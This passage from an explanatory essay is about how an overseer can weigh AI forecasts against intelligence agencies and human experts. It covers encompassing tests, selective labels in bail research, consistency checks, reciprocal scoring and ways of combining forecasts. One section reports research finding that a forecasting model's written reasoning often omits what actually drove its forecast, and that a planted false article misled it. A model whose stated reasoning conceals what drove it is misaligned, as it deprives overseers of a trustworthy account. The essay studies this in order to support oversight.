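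Romer and Romer tested the result in several ways. They left out October 1979 to December 1984, because much of the Fed's success might have come from the early 1980s, when its staff correctly expected inflation to fall sharply and commercial forecasters did not. The estimate of *c* was still around 1. Replacing the Fed's forecast with the one from the previous month, which put the Fed at a disadvantage, hardly changed the result. Using two or three commercial forecasts together instead of one weakened it slightly. The weight on the Fed's forecast fell to about 0.7 for one quarter ahead and stayed close to 1 for later quarters, but for the current quarter the Fed's forecast no longer added anything.

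The Fed's output forecasts were also informative, but *c* varied more. In some cases it was well below 1, so the commercial forecasts deserved some weight too.

The test can't show where the Fed's advantage came from. Early access to statistics is an unlikely source, because the Fed gets most figures only a few days before the public, and its advantage held for forecasts many quarters ahead. Knowledge of its own interest-rate plans also seems an unlikely source, because rate changes take at least three or four quarters to affect inflation, and the Fed's forecasts were already better one or two quarters ahead. If the staff had forecast high inflation because they knew of planned rate cuts, those forecasts should have come before cuts. They tended to come before increases, although this pattern was only marginally significant.

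Romer and Romer conclude that the Fed's staff were probably better at interpreting information, since the Fed spent far more on forecasting than any commercial firm. If so, their apparent secret knowledge was mostly skill. The difference matters to an overseer because a better AI could eventually match an agency's skill at reading public data but could not reconstruct a message that only the agency intercepted.

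The Fed's actions revealed some of what it knew. When it raised its interest-rate target by one percentage point, its staff's inflation forecast for the coming year was on average about a quarter of a point above commercial forecasts. Commercial forecasters responded by raising their forecasts by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Similarly, an outsider may learn something from whether a government evacuates its embassy, even if its intelligence agency publishes nothing.

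The Fed's advantage did not last. According to *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation*, from 1992 to 2001 the staff were more accurate than commercial forecasters only about inflation, and only over a very short horizon. Both groups also lost much of their lead over naive benchmark models in those years. The advantage described in *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* had mostly disappeared by the time that paper appeared in 2000, but outsiders could not yet see most of the forecasts that would show this. An overseer who relies on declassified records always judges an agency as it was some years earlier.

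The delay also makes it hard to test an AI in place of the commercial forecasters, because giving a new model five-year-old questions risks leakage. A fair test would require saving an AI's forecasts now and waiting until the early 2030s to compare their accuracy with that of the staff's forecasts.

### Pairing patients who look the same

The encompassing test compares the experts with the algorithm's forecast. Alur and colleagues instead compare them with everything the algorithm had to work with, so that a positive result applies to any algorithm with the same inputs. Their method has four steps:

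1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical or nearly so.
2. Count the experts' mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the experts' two judgements. Count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. If the real judgements beat almost all the shuffled ones, the experts were using something that the inputs don't contain.

They tried it on 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whom to admit. A standard risk score from 0 to 23 uses nine facts about each patient, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Admission was the right decision if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. It would also have been right for patients the doctors sent home who were back in hospital within 30 days.

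| Rule for admission | Share of patients admitted | Correct decisions | Share of bad outcomes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgement | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

Alur and colleagues found evidence that the doctors knew something beyond the nine facts, although a hospital looking only at accuracy might conclude that the doctors had nothing to add. Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions changed the number of mistakes in 44 pairs, increasing it in 42 and reducing it in 2. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, such a lopsided split would have had about a 1 in 18 billion chance. With all 1,808 possible pairs, some of them not quite identical, 66 swaps increased the number of mistakes and 4 reduced it.

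A doctor can ask, for example, whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score leaves this out, and the patient's electronic record may too.

The doctors' extra knowledge was real but improved their overall accuracy only slightly. Shuffling their decisions within all 1,808 pairs would have reduced the number of correct decisions by 62 on average, or 1.7% of the patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 was 24 percentage points more accurate than the doctors' decisions, although it missed more than a quarter of the bad outcomes. A hospital would probably do best to use both the score and whatever the doctors learn from talking to patients.

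The doctors may also have helped cause some of the outcomes that proved them right. Urgent hospital treatment counted as a bad outcome, and patients sent home were less likely to get it. Alur and colleagues think this matters little here, because a different specialist decided on the treatment and patients who had to return also counted.

Matching is easy with nine inputs. An AI forecaster may read hundreds of articles for each question, so no two questions will have the same inputs, and the method works poorly with so many. An overseer could instead pair questions to which the AI gave the same probability and swap the agency's forecasts. That would show whether the agency could improve this particular AI's forecasts. A better AI might still get the same improvement from public sources.

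### Outcomes that nobody sees

These tests require an outcome for every case, but experts' decisions often prevent one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a company that made small loans. If a loan officer approved a loan that an AI would have refused, the company's records showed whether the borrower repaid. If the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, no one could know whether the applicant would have repaid, so the company could not check the AI where it was more lenient than its officers. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

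Bail decisions have the same problem. A US judge who releases a defendant before trial will learn whether that person commits a crime or fails to return to court, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done. A judge who jails someone because of a threat overheard in the courtroom may be using excellent private information or may be wrong, and the court's records look the same either way.

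*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) deals with part of this problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. Imagine that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. If the court assigns cases more or less at random, both groups see similar defendants. Researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, whose behaviour after release is on record, and have an algorithm remove the 10 who look riskiest from their records. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 got into trouble, it chose better than the strict judges did.

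This comparison doesn't require any guesses about jailed defendants. However, the algorithm benefits from the lenient judges' decisions to jail the first 10 people, which may have been based on things they noticed in court. The result therefore shows only who is better at choosing the next 10 people to jail, not what would happen if an algorithm made all the decisions.

Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, using released defendants with similar records. In one simulation, an algorithm could cut crime, which here mainly means failing to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures are too optimistic if judges had good private information, because the jailed defendants would then have been riskier than released ones with similar records. The comparison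 could also be unfair to judges who cared about outcomes other than the one the algorithm predicted.

### Experts who overrule the algorithm

Many courts now show judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them overrule it, so researchers can study whether overrides improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended jailing.

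A judge may overrule an algorithm because of a general preference for leniency, which would not show whether the judge is skilled. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. Some of the algorithm's 80% had been in jail, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. For a given group, such as everyone below a certain risk score, they measured how misconduct among released defendants changed from stricter judges to more lenient ones. They then extended that trend to a hypothetical judge who released the whole group.

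On average, the judges did worse than the algorithm. Their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm.

These shares depend heavily on the estimates for jailed defendants. Depending on whether all of them would have behaved well or all of them badly, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Extending the trend is reasonable, since many judges released nearly everyone in the lower-risk groups, and other ways of extending it gave similar results. In a different analysis, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges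 make decisions*.

The better judges seem to have known something the algorithm did not. They overruled it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that imitated the judges' decisions using only the information the first one had. The better judges outperformed the imitations of them, which suggests that their private information helped. The other judges did worse than their imitations, so whatever else they considered was mostly adding noise. An overseer could try this on an intelligence agency by training a model to reproduce its forecasts from public information and checking whether the agency forecasts better than the model.

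In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, and the others to demographic factors such as race. The others were also more likely to have worked in law enforcement. After a defendant in another case committed a serious violent crime while on release, these judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

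An average across all the judges would have hidden the 10% who were better. Similarly, an agency's Middle East specialists could know things that an AI doesn't even if its oil analysts add nothing, so an overseer should test the two groups separately where there are enough past cases. There usually won't be enough. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably.

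A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to the judge. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 cases. In a random half of them, the judge saw a risk score's recommendation either to require cash bail or to release the defendant without a deposit. Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

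The trial did not remove the selective labels problem. In the half without recommendations, the judge required cash bail in 89 of 943 cases in which the score favoured release. Nobody knows how many of those 89 people would have behaved well without cash bail. The score was right about those who would have, and the judge was right about the rest. Because the number could be anything from none to all 89, the difference in error rates could lie anywhere in a range about 19 percentage points wide, using data from that half alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues used both halves to narrow the range.

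They also tested a language model, Llama 3, on the facts that went into the risk score, and it too was harsher and less accurate than the judge. Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026, and it was given only a dozen facts about each person, so this is poor evidence about what a current AI could do with the full case file. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on AI in courts and finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

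Even a modest influence of the AI on experts makes it harder to test what they know independently. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a recommendation of leniency made lenient bail decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Experts who have seen the AI's answer may move towards it, which leaves fewer disagreements to learn from. If the AI has already absorbed an agency's public warning, like the one about Ukraine, an encompassing test could give the agency no weight. The overseer should record both forecasts before either side sees the other's.

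### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A good warning can worsen an agency's forecasting record if the government acts on it and prevents the attack. Suppose an agency gives each of 20 planned attacks an 80% chance of happening, and an AI gives each a 30% chance. If nobody responds and 16 attacks happen, the agency's Brier score is 0.16 and the AI's is 0.41, where lower is better. If the government instead reinforces the border each time and stops half of those 16, the agency's score worsens to 0.40 and the AI's improves to 0.25. The agency then looks like the worse forecaster, although it knew just as much in both cases.

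An encompassing test would go wrong in the same way. If the response stopped nine out of ten attacks, only 8% of the attacks that the agency gave an 80% chance would happen. That could be lower than the rate among attacks it considered unlikely, and in that case the test would give the agency a negative weight. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method also ignores the possibility that decisions based on a forecast change the outcome.

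As with bail, the record does not include what would have happened if nobody had acted. Excluding every case in which the government responded would not solve this, because governments respond most to the warnings they find most convincing, so the remaining cases would omit much of the agency's best work.

Predictions are safer to score when they come due before a response can take effect. The Fed's forecasts for the next quarter or two are useful because changes in interest rates take longer than that to affect inflation. Similarly, if a government needs a month to respond, its agency could forecast whether an army will move fuel and field hospitals to the border next week. Predictions about facts that are already settled, such as whether a leader has signed an order, are also safe to score if the facts later come to light.

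The overseer can also ask an agency for two probabilities in advance, one if the government responds and one if it doesn't, and score whichever applies. This makes it harder for the agency to claim afterwards that every false alarm was an attack it had prevented. For example, an agency might forecast an 80% chance of attack if the government does nothing and a 20% chance if it reinforces the border. When the government reinforces the border, the overseer can score only the 20% forecast, so a record of successful warnings can support the agency's 20% forecasts without testing its 80% ones.

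## What can be judged when no outcome will arrive in time?

Without outcomes, an overseer can catch some bad forecasts, but no method reliably shows which of two sensible forecasts is more accurate. For example, a government planning its defences may want to know the chance of a nuclear war before 2050. A government considering sanctions wants to know how its rival would respond to them, which nobody will find out if it never imposes them.

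AI forecasters have roughly matched the best human forecasters at predicting public events a few weeks or months away, but that skill may not carry over to questions about the distant future or about policies nobody has tried. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence that an overseer can check today.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

An overseer can immediately check whether probabilities obey the rules of logic, as they must. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, give the example of a forecaster who puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. That forecaster must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. Otherwise, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't reveal which.

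Suppose an AI gives an 80% chance that one country will attack another by 2045 and, in a separate session, a 30% chance that it won't. These probabilities add up to 110% instead of 100%. If the AI had to trade at prices matching these probabilities, someone could sell it a contract for 80 cents that pays $1 if the attack happens and another for 30 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, making 10 cents either way.

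A set of bets that guarantees a profit like this is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities are consistent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per $1 contract traded. In the example, that profit is 5 cents, and moving each forecast by five percentage points, to 75% and 25%, would remove the contradiction.

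That correction also improves the average Brier score of the two forecasts, from 0.065 to 0.0625 if the attack happens and from 0.565 to 0.5625 if it doesn't. The gain is certain but tiny, and it applies only to the average. If the attack happens, the forecast the overseer cares about scores worse at the corrected 75% than it would have at 80%.

An overseer can run the same checks on an agency that gives numbers, because they don't require seeing its evidence. In practice this is harder than testing an AI, which can answer each question in a new session with no memory of the others. Analysts will notice that two questions are related and make their answers match. If different analysts answer the two questions, a contradiction may only mean that the analysts disagree.

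### Does consistency predict accuracy?

Fluri and colleagues found many contradictions in the forecasts of 2023 language models. When they asked for the chance that an event would happen and the chance that it wouldn't, the two answers missed a total of 100% by more than 20 points in 53% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 11% for GPT-4. They did not compare these forecasts with outcomes. They also tested chess programs that play far better than any human, and these sometimes evaluated the same position very differently after the board was rotated. The more consistent programs were not necessarily the stronger players.

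In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ran ten kinds of consistency check on a range of language models. They measured the correlation between the models' inconsistency and their Brier scores, which reflect forecast error against actual outcomes. A correlation near 1 means that the more consistent models were also more accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news articles |
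|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same forecast when reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster can pass the simplest checks without knowing anything. One who answers 50% to every question passes the second and third but fails the first, because 50% of 50% is 25%. This may partly explain why the first check was the best guide to accuracy.

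More recent models show a closer relationship between consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 of them 14 logically related questions about the next day's return on each of 98 stocks. The models' rankings for consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Consistency also separated the models more clearly, with 101 of the 105 pairs differing significantly in consistency and only 32 in Brier score. But daily stock returns are very hard to predict, so accuracy on these questions probably depends mostly on knowing how often returns fall in each range. A model that gets those frequencies right will also tend to give consistent probabilities, so the relationship could be weaker for questions about wars or elections.

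Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to remove contradictions, the model passed more of the consistency checks they had adjusted for but did not become reliably better at forecasting. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports mixed results from a similar adjustment on factual statements. Reconciling each statement with its negation raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, but forcing reworded versions of a statement to agree lowered it from 50% to 47%. Training a model to pass consistency checks could therefore make those checks a worse guide to its accuracy.

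A model's consistency also depends on how an overseer asks the questions. Andrews and Sarkar found that one model, GPT-OSS-120B, became almost perfectly consistent when it saw all 14 questions at once, and significantly less consistent when the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. An overseer should ask related questions separately and try adding irrelevant details, since a forecast that changes with such details deserves little trust.

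These consistency checks work at any time horizon. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about returns on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was 0.7 to 0.8 cents per contract, compared with 0.2 cents for the next day. The wording of the questions had also changed, so the longer horizon may not fully explain the difference. Even perfect consistency would not settle a dispute between an AI that puts the chance of an attack at 80% and an agency that puts it at 30%, because both pass if they put the chance of no attack at 20% and 70% respectively.

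### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring compares each person's forecast with other people's forecasts instead of the missing outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing accurate forecasters into two separate groups and paying each person according to how close they come to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to try hard to find the right answer, each person can best predict that group's median by doing the same.

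They tested the idea on 1,284 online participants, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases, less than a month ahead. One randomly chosen group competed for prizes based on outcomes, another competed to match a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the typical member of the first group was 0.53 standard deviations more accurate than the unrewarded group's average, compared with 0.52 in the second group and 0.34 in the unrewarded group itself, where a few very bad forecasts had pulled the average down. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than scoring by outcomes (0.51 against 0.61).

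The experiment shows that predicting good forecasters' answers can motivate people about as well as predicting events. It used short-range questions and a panel with a proven record on them, so it doesn't show that the method works for questions about 2100. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimate how 13 US policies would affect Covid-19 deaths. The teams' forecasts converged, and the researchers consider the resulting recommendations sound in hindsight, but nobody could observe what would have happened under the policies the government did not choose.

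The main weakness of scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another is that they can all make the same error. Analysts who all believed in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction would have scored well. Two AI forecasters built on the same model could predict each other almost perfectly and both be wrong.

Lazy answers can also be self-reinforcing. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. As long as they agree, nobody gains by changing their answer. Adding one person the others know is diligent solves this in theory, because the others then have to do the work to match that person.

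Reciprocal scoring also discourages people from using private information, which makes it a poor way to compare an agency with outsiders. Suppose analysts have intercepted an order sending troops home and believe the chance of an attack is 30%, but expect public forecasters to say 80%. If their penalty is the squared gap from the public forecast, they expect a penalty of 0.25 for reporting 30% and none for reporting 80%. Karger and colleagues suggest using teams so large that somebody on the other side will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%, but outsiders won't find a classified intercept however many of them there are.

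An agency could instead set up two teams with the same clearance and have each predict the other's judgments. This could reward careful work on the secret file, but it would not reveal that the intercepted order was a forgery if both teams believed it was real.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls scores for predicting another group's forecast a silver standard and recommends pairing them with outcomes wherever possible. Forecasters would predict both the event and the other group's forecast of it. Their prediction of the forecast can be scored within days, and years later the outcome shows whether that early score reflected their accuracy about the event.

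### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Another approach is to score forecasts on near-term questions related to the distant one. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest choosing several early-warning signs that are closely related to the long-range outcome but not to one another. The largest attempt at something similar is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. It included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

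The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the median superforecaster 1%. The two groups disagreed most about the risk from AI. Few people changed their minds during four months of discussion, even though the organisers paid for persuasive arguments.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Forecasters' near-term accuracy was also almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-range risk. These results would have told an overseer very little about which long-range view came from better forecasters.

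With only 38 questions for ranking individuals, a weak relationship could have gone unnoticed. People who expected little to change also had an advantage. A rule that always predicted no change beat the typical individual, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

Experts and superforecasters tied overall, but their relative accuracy differed by subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the results that occurred, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was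 $7.50. Experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on energy.

The olympiad question also shows that reciprocal scoring can fail when forecasters share an error. Anyone rewarded for matching the superforecasters would have done best by answering about 2%. Across the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction, but near-term accuracy was not associated with higher or lower estimates. An overseer could therefore reach different conclusions depending on whether they used reciprocal scoring or near-term accuracy as a substitute for outcomes.

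Near-term questions can help show which of two long-range views is right only if the people who hold those views answer them differently. According to the tournament's report, as quoted in a comment under the institute's announcement, the people most and least worried about AI showed surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators. The outcomes of those indicators will therefore provide little evidence for either side over the other.

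Questions that do divide the groups may be informative only if something surprising happens. One such question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If an overseer starts with 50% trust in each group, a yes would raise trust in the experts' forecast to 90%, while a no would raise trust in the superforecasters' forecast only to 52%. Even a yes would mainly be evidence about how fast AI develops, since AI could advance quickly without causing extinction.

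### Does readable reasoning count in the AI's favour?

An AI forecaster can provide pages of reasoning, while secrecy rules may stop an agency from showing any of its own. The AI's reasoning is useful mainly because a reader might find a mistake in it, such as a misread date or an unreliable source.

Finding a mistake in an AI's reasoning is usually stronger evidence about its forecast than finding none. Suppose half of an AI's forecasts are good, and a reader would find a serious error in the reasoning behind 20% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. Finding an error lowers the chance that a forecast is good from 50% to 9%, while finding none raises it only to 55%. The reader would have to be much better at spotting errors for finding none to count strongly in the AI's favour.

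The written reasoning may also leave out what produced the forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues tested this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), using a small model trained for forecasting that received news articles with each question. They removed one article at a time and ran the model again. In 460 cases this changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, but in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally did between repeated runs. In those cases, someone reading only the reasoning could not have known how much the removed article mattered.

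The 23% figure is rough. The researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and strings of characters, which can miss a small but important edit. Each forecast was also an average of only three runs, so some of the shifts may have been due to chance.

The model disclosed its use of false evidence much more often. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article to each of 489 questions, the model accepted the article and cited it in 81% of them, and accepted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%. This supports the case for readable reasoning, because a reader who knew the article was false could have found the problem. It also shows that bad evidence easily misled the model.

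Another test suggests that the reasoning often came after the decision. When a larger version of the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, its answers to the main set of questions matched its usual answers with reasoning 67% of the time, and its stated confidence was almost the same. Reasoning improved its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Both versions are far smaller than the leading AI systems, which also search for their own evidence, so these percentages may not apply to those systems.

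An overseer can test what an AI's forecast depends on without trusting its written reasoning. If the AI forecasts an 80% chance of an attack and cites a report of troop movements, the overseer can remove the report, ask again and see whether the forecast falls. An agency can't run this test on its analysts because it can't make them forget the report. Being able to rerun an AI on altered evidence may be more useful than being able to read its explanation, although the test doesn't show whether the forecast is right.

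### Conditional questions and simulated worlds

Researchers want to know whether AI's success on ordinary questions extends to conditional ones, such as how a rival would respond if a government imposed sanctions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, and he reports that the AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute expected better measurements within a few months.

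Accurate conditional forecasts can still mislead a government about what its actions would cause. Suppose that reinforcing a border halves the risk of attack, from 60% to 30% when there are signs of danger and from 10% to 5% when there are none. Suppose also that the two situations are equally common, and that the government reinforces the border in 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. Attacks would then follow 27.5% of the decisions to reinforce but only 15% of the decisions not to. A perfect forecaster would give these figures, from which a careless reader would conclude that reinforcement provokes attacks.

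Karger and colleagues try to avoid this by asking what would happen if the government adopted a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. Nobody can score both answers, because only one of the two futures will happen.

A simulation can be run both with and without an intervention. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) use a city-building game, the strategy game FreeCiv and a model of epidemics. They pause a simulated world, describe it to an AI and ask for forecasts. They then replay the world 1,000 times from the same point to closely estimate each event's true probability. They can also change one thing, such as vaccinating half the population, and replay it again.

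Researchers tested 24 language models on forecasting events in the strategy game FreeCiv. They told each model one true fact about what happened after the game was paused and let it revise a related forecast. Where the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction about nine times in ten. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. Even with the added fact, no model beat a simple base rate taken from other games. Without it, no model beat the base rate on events with a true probability between 5% and 95%, although nine did on rarer events. The models' difficulty was therefore partly in forecasting the game itself, not only in using the added fact.

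The models did better on vaccination, where all 23 in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. Without vaccination, only 7 of 24 beat a standard set of epidemic equations that used the same information.

The simulations also produce enough rare events to score forecasts of them. In the city game, the unlikely events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. An overseer should be wary of an AI's estimate for a rare disaster even if the AI has a good record on ordinary questions.

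These results may understate what AI can do, because Lee and colleagues generally used the models' lowest reasoning settings and gave them only a partial description of each world. Simulated worlds are simpler than real ones, but the models showed at least one weakness in both. They set the upper ends of their long-range estimates too low in FreeCiv and for historical measles outbreaks in the US. For measles, 82% of outcomes 20 weeks ahead exceeded a level that only 25% should have exceeded.

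Researchers also want to test whether AI can forecast its own progress. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and it solved one.

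## What should an overseer do when the AI and the experts disagree?

An overseer who has a record of past disagreements should usually combine the two forecasts, giving each the weight that the record supports. Without a record, equal weights are a sensible starting point. Which action to take depends on the combined forecast and also on how bad each possible mistake would be.

Suppose again that an AI puts the chance of an attack at 80% and an agency puts it at 30%. Four policies give four different answers:

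| Policy | Chance of attack | Works best when |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the source with the better record (here, the AI) | 80% | One source is clearly better and the other adds nothing |
| Give both equal weight | 55% | There is no usable record |
| Combine them with weights learned from past cases | 63% | Both have answered many of the same questions |
| Keep the agency's view until the AI meets a set standard | 30% | Trusting the AI wrongly would do the most harm |

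### Following the better record

People often defer to better-informed advisers. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006), the philosopher Adam Elga gives the example of a local weather forecaster. If she puts the chance of rain at 60%, so does he, because she has all his weather information and more, and he trusts her judgement.

This policy is simple and stops overseers from choosing whichever answer they prefer. IFP adds that outsiders can judge forecasters with public scores more easily than they can judge experts. Someone seeking advice may therefore be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert, even if the best expert would beat both. Similarly, an overseer can pick a leading AI from a public ranking but has to take the agency as it is.

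Elga thinks complete deference is rarely right. If a weather forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. People can also be wrong about who is a good adviser.

A more common problem is that the better forecaster lacks some of the evidence. Elga imagines that he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and that the forecaster, who doesn't know this, puts the chance of rain at 5%. He should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding, which Elga calls treating her as a guru.

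An overseer with the right clearance could run a copy of the AI on a classified network and give it the agency's file. If the AI's forecast fell from 80% to 40%, the secret evidence would explain most of the disagreement. If it stayed near 80%, the AI and the agency would be interpreting the same evidence differently. An overseer who can't arrange this and adopts the AI's 80% ignores whatever only the agency knows.

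### Giving both equal weight

Philosophers have mostly discussed disagreement between "peers", who have the same evidence and are equally reliable. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people whose thermometers have been equally accurate in the past but now read 68 and 72 degrees. Neither has any reason to favour their own. On the equal weight view, the same goes for opinions, so if one peer is 50% confident in a claim and the other is 10% confident, both should move to 30%. Elga defends this view, and Kelly describes David Christensen as sympathetic to it.

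Elga's main argument is that someone who favours their own opinion could look back over many disagreements with a peer, assume that the peer had made most of the mistakes, and conclude that the peer was the worse judge. That conclusion would be absurd if nobody had checked who was right. An agency would make the same mistake if it counted every disagreement with an AI as an error by the AI.

Kelly rejects equal weight as a general rule. He prefers the view that what people should believe depends on the evidence they share as well as on each other's opinions. If two jurors heard the same testimony and only one understood it, that juror may not have to move halfway towards the other. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises a different problem. Many philosophers reject the equal weight view, so anyone who accepts it seems bound to become less confident in it.

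Neither objection matters much to an overseer who only needs a working rule. Kelly accepts that the two thermometers deserve equal weight when their readings are the only evidence, and an overseer who can't assess either side's reasoning is in nearly that position. The bigger difficulty is that an AI and an agency are not peers, because they have different evidence and one is probably more reliable. An overseer would therefore do best to give them equal weight until a track record shows which deserves more. Elga says his view can be extended to advisers who are better or worse than oneself.

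### Which past cases count

A source can have the better average score and still be the worse one to follow in a dispute. Suppose the AI and the agency have both answered 500 questions. On 450 of them, their forecasts were about 10 percentage points apart, and the AI's Brier score was better by an average of 0.01. On the other 50, they were at least 30 points apart, and the agency's score was better by an average of 0.06. The AI's average score over all 500 questions is better by 0.003, but the agency did better on the sharp disagreements, where the overseer has to choose between them.

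An overseer should therefore decide how large a gap between the AI and the experts counts as a disagreement, then score the disagreements separately. The overseer has to set this cut-off before the outcomes are known, or someone could pick the one that favours their preferred source.

The direction of the disagreement matters too. An agency that intercepts an attack order will give a much higher probability of attack than an AI that reads only the news. When the agency gives the lower probability, it may have reassuring evidence or it may have found nothing. A good record of raising alarms would not show that the agency is right to forecast 30% when the AI forecasts 80%.

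With enough similar cases, the overseer could estimate the probability from how often the events happened, without a formula. If the AI had said about 80% and the agency about 30% on 40 earlier questions, and 25 of those events had happened, the best estimate for the next one would be about 63%. Few records contain 40 such cases, so the overseer needs a method that uses disagreements of every size.

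### Combining forecasts with learned weights

One such method adds the forecasts together as log-odds. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and a 30% chance means odds of 3 to 7. The natural logarithms of these odds are 1.386 and −0.847. A 50% chance has log-odds of zero. Suppose that past cases support a weight of 0.7 for the AI and 0.5 for the agency:

combined log-odds = 0.7 × 1.386 + 0.5 × (−0.847) = 0.547

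This converts back to a probability of about 63%. An overseer can estimate the weights by regression, as in an encompassing test, but with log-odds in place of probabilities.

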